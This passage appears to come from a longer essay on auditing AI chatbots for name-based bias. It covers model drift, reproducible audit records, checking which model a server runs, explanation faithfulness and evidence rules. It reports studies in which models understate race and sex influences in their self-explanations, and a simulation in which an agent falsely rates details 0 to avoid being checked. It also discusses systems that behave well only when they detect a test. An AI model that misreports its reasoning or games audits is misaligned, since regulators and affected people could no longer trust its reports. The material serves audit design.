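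The distribution also stays fixed only while the company does not change its service. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked four models in September 2025 whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had the same name but gave a significantly different pattern of results. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but by about a fifth less than before.

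The six firms whose documents Facchini reviewed promised between zero and six months' notice of model changes, whereas New York City accepts a bias audit for a year. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the model changes. The preference for elite universities appeared in every model at every date, so a group-level finding may still hold after the model changes. But university prestige isn't a protected attribute, and gaps by sex or race may be less durable.

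### A record that another party could check

A regulator does not need to trust an auditor as much if someone else can repeat the audit. Repeating the audit of a single response would require a record of the following items.

| Item | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The complete input, including the company's hidden instructions (the system text) and the user's stored memory | Testing a different prompt from the one that produced the response |
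| The model version that the server reported | Testing a successor, or a substitute under the same name |
| The decoding settings, such as temperature | A gap that the settings have widened or narrowed |
| The seed or generator state, and the sampler's code | Mistaking new noise for an effect of the name |
| Every rerun with its time, including reruns of the unchanged message | Reporting ordinary instability as bias, or leaving out unwelcome runs |
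| Several cues for the same attribute | Mistaking a quirk of one name for an effect of sex |
| A planted disparity | A reassuring result from a test that couldn't have found anything |
| Runs through the deployed product | A result that holds only in the laboratory |

In Facchini's study, the software saved every prompt to a file. The files from September 2025 and September 2026 are byte-for-byte identical, so a change of wording can't explain the change in GPT-4.1's answers. But in 2025 the software didn't record which model the server reported using, so Facchini presents a change of model under the same name as an interpretation, not a proven cause. The missing record matters because such substitutions do happen. In October 2026, Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

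A server's report of which model version it is running could also be false. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check the report by comparing the service's tokens with those predicted by a trusted copy of the model using the same seed. Harmless numerical differences between computers leave most tokens unchanged, so a large mismatch suggests a different model or different settings. The method detected compressed versions of the model almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

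This requires someone outside the company to have a trusted copy of the model, which makers of commercial models may refuse to provide. *IMMACULATE* (2026) offers a way around this. The auditor sends requests that look like any other user's, and the company must then prove how closely its calculations followed those of the model it claims to run. The proof doesn't require a second computer to reproduce every digit.

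To plant a disparity in Laura's case, the auditor could generate 770 answers with "Thomas" on file, label half of them "Laura", and replace some "negotiate" answers in that half with "accept" answers until "accept" was 10 points more common. The grader and the statistical test should detect a gap of that size about four times in five. This doesn't test whether the swapped name reached the model, but the auditor can check that by asking the chatbot for the user's name.

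Developers usually reach a model through a programming interface, which may lack the consumer product's instructions, memory and filters. An auditor can copy these into the prompt, run most of the test through the interface, and then run fewer messages through the product to see whether the results agree. Each run in the product should start from a fresh copy of Laura's memory, or earlier answers may influence later ones. The messages should also look like ordinary use, since Vohra and Ravikiran found that models nearly always recognise an obvious audit.

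### Asking the model for its reasons

Asking the chatbot whether Laura's name had affected its advice would take much less work, but its answer might not match the calculation that led to "accept". The model would generate that answer by predicting text, as it did the advice. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models gave stereotyped answers and justified them without mentioning the feature that had influenced them.

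*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that didn't. Incomplete explanations are the greater danger in a discrimination case, because an explanation can give a true, innocent-sounding reason and still omit that race or sex changed the outcome.

Models' explanations do have some value. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that they help to predict how a model will behave in other cases, but it also includes a striking failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and gave occupation as the main reason. When the researchers changed the person from White to Black and from never married to divorced, the model reversed its prediction, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marriage. (Both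 details changed at once, so the example can't show which one mattered.)

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' explanations of their answers with their behaviour. Five models answered questions and rated, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the question had influenced their answer. The researchers then altered each part three times and recorded how often the answer changed. On 200 questions about social stereotypes, the models often understated the influence of race, sex and other aspects of identity.

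One of their examples is weaker evidence against the model than it appears. In the story, Helen does badly on the maths part of an interview and John does well, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answers that John is good at maths. The model rated the influence of gender at 0, but its answer changed when the researchers altered the gender. If they did this by swapping the two people's identities, as they describe doing for these questions, a fair model should change its answer too, because Helen would then have done well.

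The paper's main argument concerns a developer who rewards models for accurate self-reports but can check only some of them. Suppose altering one detail changes the answer half the time. An honest rating of 0.5 can never exactly match the share of changed answers in three trials, so under a squared-error penalty the model loses 0.083 points on average whenever the auditor checks that detail. If the auditor checks only the details that the model rates as important, the model can avoid this loss by rating the detail 0. If the auditor also checks some details regardless of their ratings, the model loses an average of 0.333 points whenever the auditor checks a detail it falsely rated 0.

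In a simulation, an agent that calculated its best strategy rated 36.9% of the details 0 when its ratings determined which details were checked. When the researchers reserved 10% of the checks for details chosen regardless of rating, about 98% of the agent's ratings were truthful. Real models responded in the same way when the prompt listed the payoffs, but much less reliably when they had to work out the payoffs themselves. Zhang and colleagues ran everything at temperature 0 on standard test questions, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is unknown.

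This advice is sound even if today's models don't behave this way, because a company that chooses which influences to disclose has a similar incentive. An auditor should test the influence of sex and race whether or not they appear in the model's explanation or the company's disclosures. The auditor can use the model's explanation to find other influences to test, but should give almost no weight to a statement in it that the name didn't matter.

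### Retired models, private data and company tests

By the time Laura complains, the company may have retired the model that advised her, and testing its successor is a poor substitute. Facchini found that successor models also preferred elite universities, but to a significantly different degree than their predecessors. A result from the new model could therefore support a suspicion about the old one, but it would not establish Laura's odds.

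It would be better for regulators to make companies keep each model version, with its settings, until the deadline for complaints has passed. Stewart would add a presumption in the complainant's favour if the company had not kept the version used for the decision. This is how courts treat a party that destroys evidence. An employer that rents its model from another company does not control which versions are kept, so its contract would have to require the supplier to keep old ones.

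Keeping records for audits conflicts with users' privacy. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes how a court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to retain its output logs, including chats users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this violated its users' privacy. An individual audit needs far fewer records, and Laura can consent to the release of her own conversation. But her stored memory may mention other people, and deleting those passages would change the prompt. The company could instead run the test on the full text under supervision and release only the number of "accept" answers under each name.

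Auditors need data from many people to support claims about groups, but they don't have to show one another the messages. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes audits in which hospitals, employers or civil-society groups query a model with their own confidential cases. Each participant shares only four numbers: how many cases it tested from each of two groups, and how many in each group received a favourable decision. Adding up these counts gives the same gap between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions as one large audit would.

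This makes it easy to cheat, because nobody can check the underlying cases. In a simple version with 22 participants, two liars were enough to make a clearly unfair model look fair. Biswas and colleagues therefore collect the numbers in rounds and give less weight to participants whose reports don't fit their own earlier ones. With this defence, a very or moderately unfair model never passed as fair, even when 49% of the participants were dishonest. The defence assumes that the liars don't coordinate, which seems optimistic if one company is behind them all.

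Courts have already faced the question of whether to rely on a developer's tests of its own software. In 2015 a California appeals court refused to let a defendant examine the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence, partly because published studies had already validated it. In 2021 a New Jersey court ordered access, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven studies presented to the court. Cen and colleagues found that courts had refused to order disclosure in 21 of 24 disputes over the program. They also describe a similar program whose code, once disclosed, revealed an undocumented design choice that could overstate the likelihood of guilt.

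They argue that one kind of access can often replace another, and that a court should ask what a claim requires before ordering a company to reveal its most sensitive material. Laura's auditor only needs to run her full input several hundred times on the right version of the model and have somebody replay her answer from the stored generator state, probably on the company's own computers. The auditor doesn't need to see the training data or take away the model's weights.

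The company could reproduce Laura's original answer honestly and still fabricate the answer for "Thomas", so an independent expert should run the code or watch it run. The auditor should also keep a separate copy of the results. In the *New York Times* case, OpenAI provided two computers for the newspapers' lawyers to search its training data. The search results on one of them disappeared, and each side blamed the other.

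A company could also build a system that behaves well only when it detects a test, as some carmakers did with emissions. Stewart suggests unannounced tests by regulators, logs that show whether the system processes test requests differently, and penalties if it does. For Laura's chatbot, the regulator could choose the names and messages in secret and send them from ordinary accounts over several weeks, mixed in with real users' questions.
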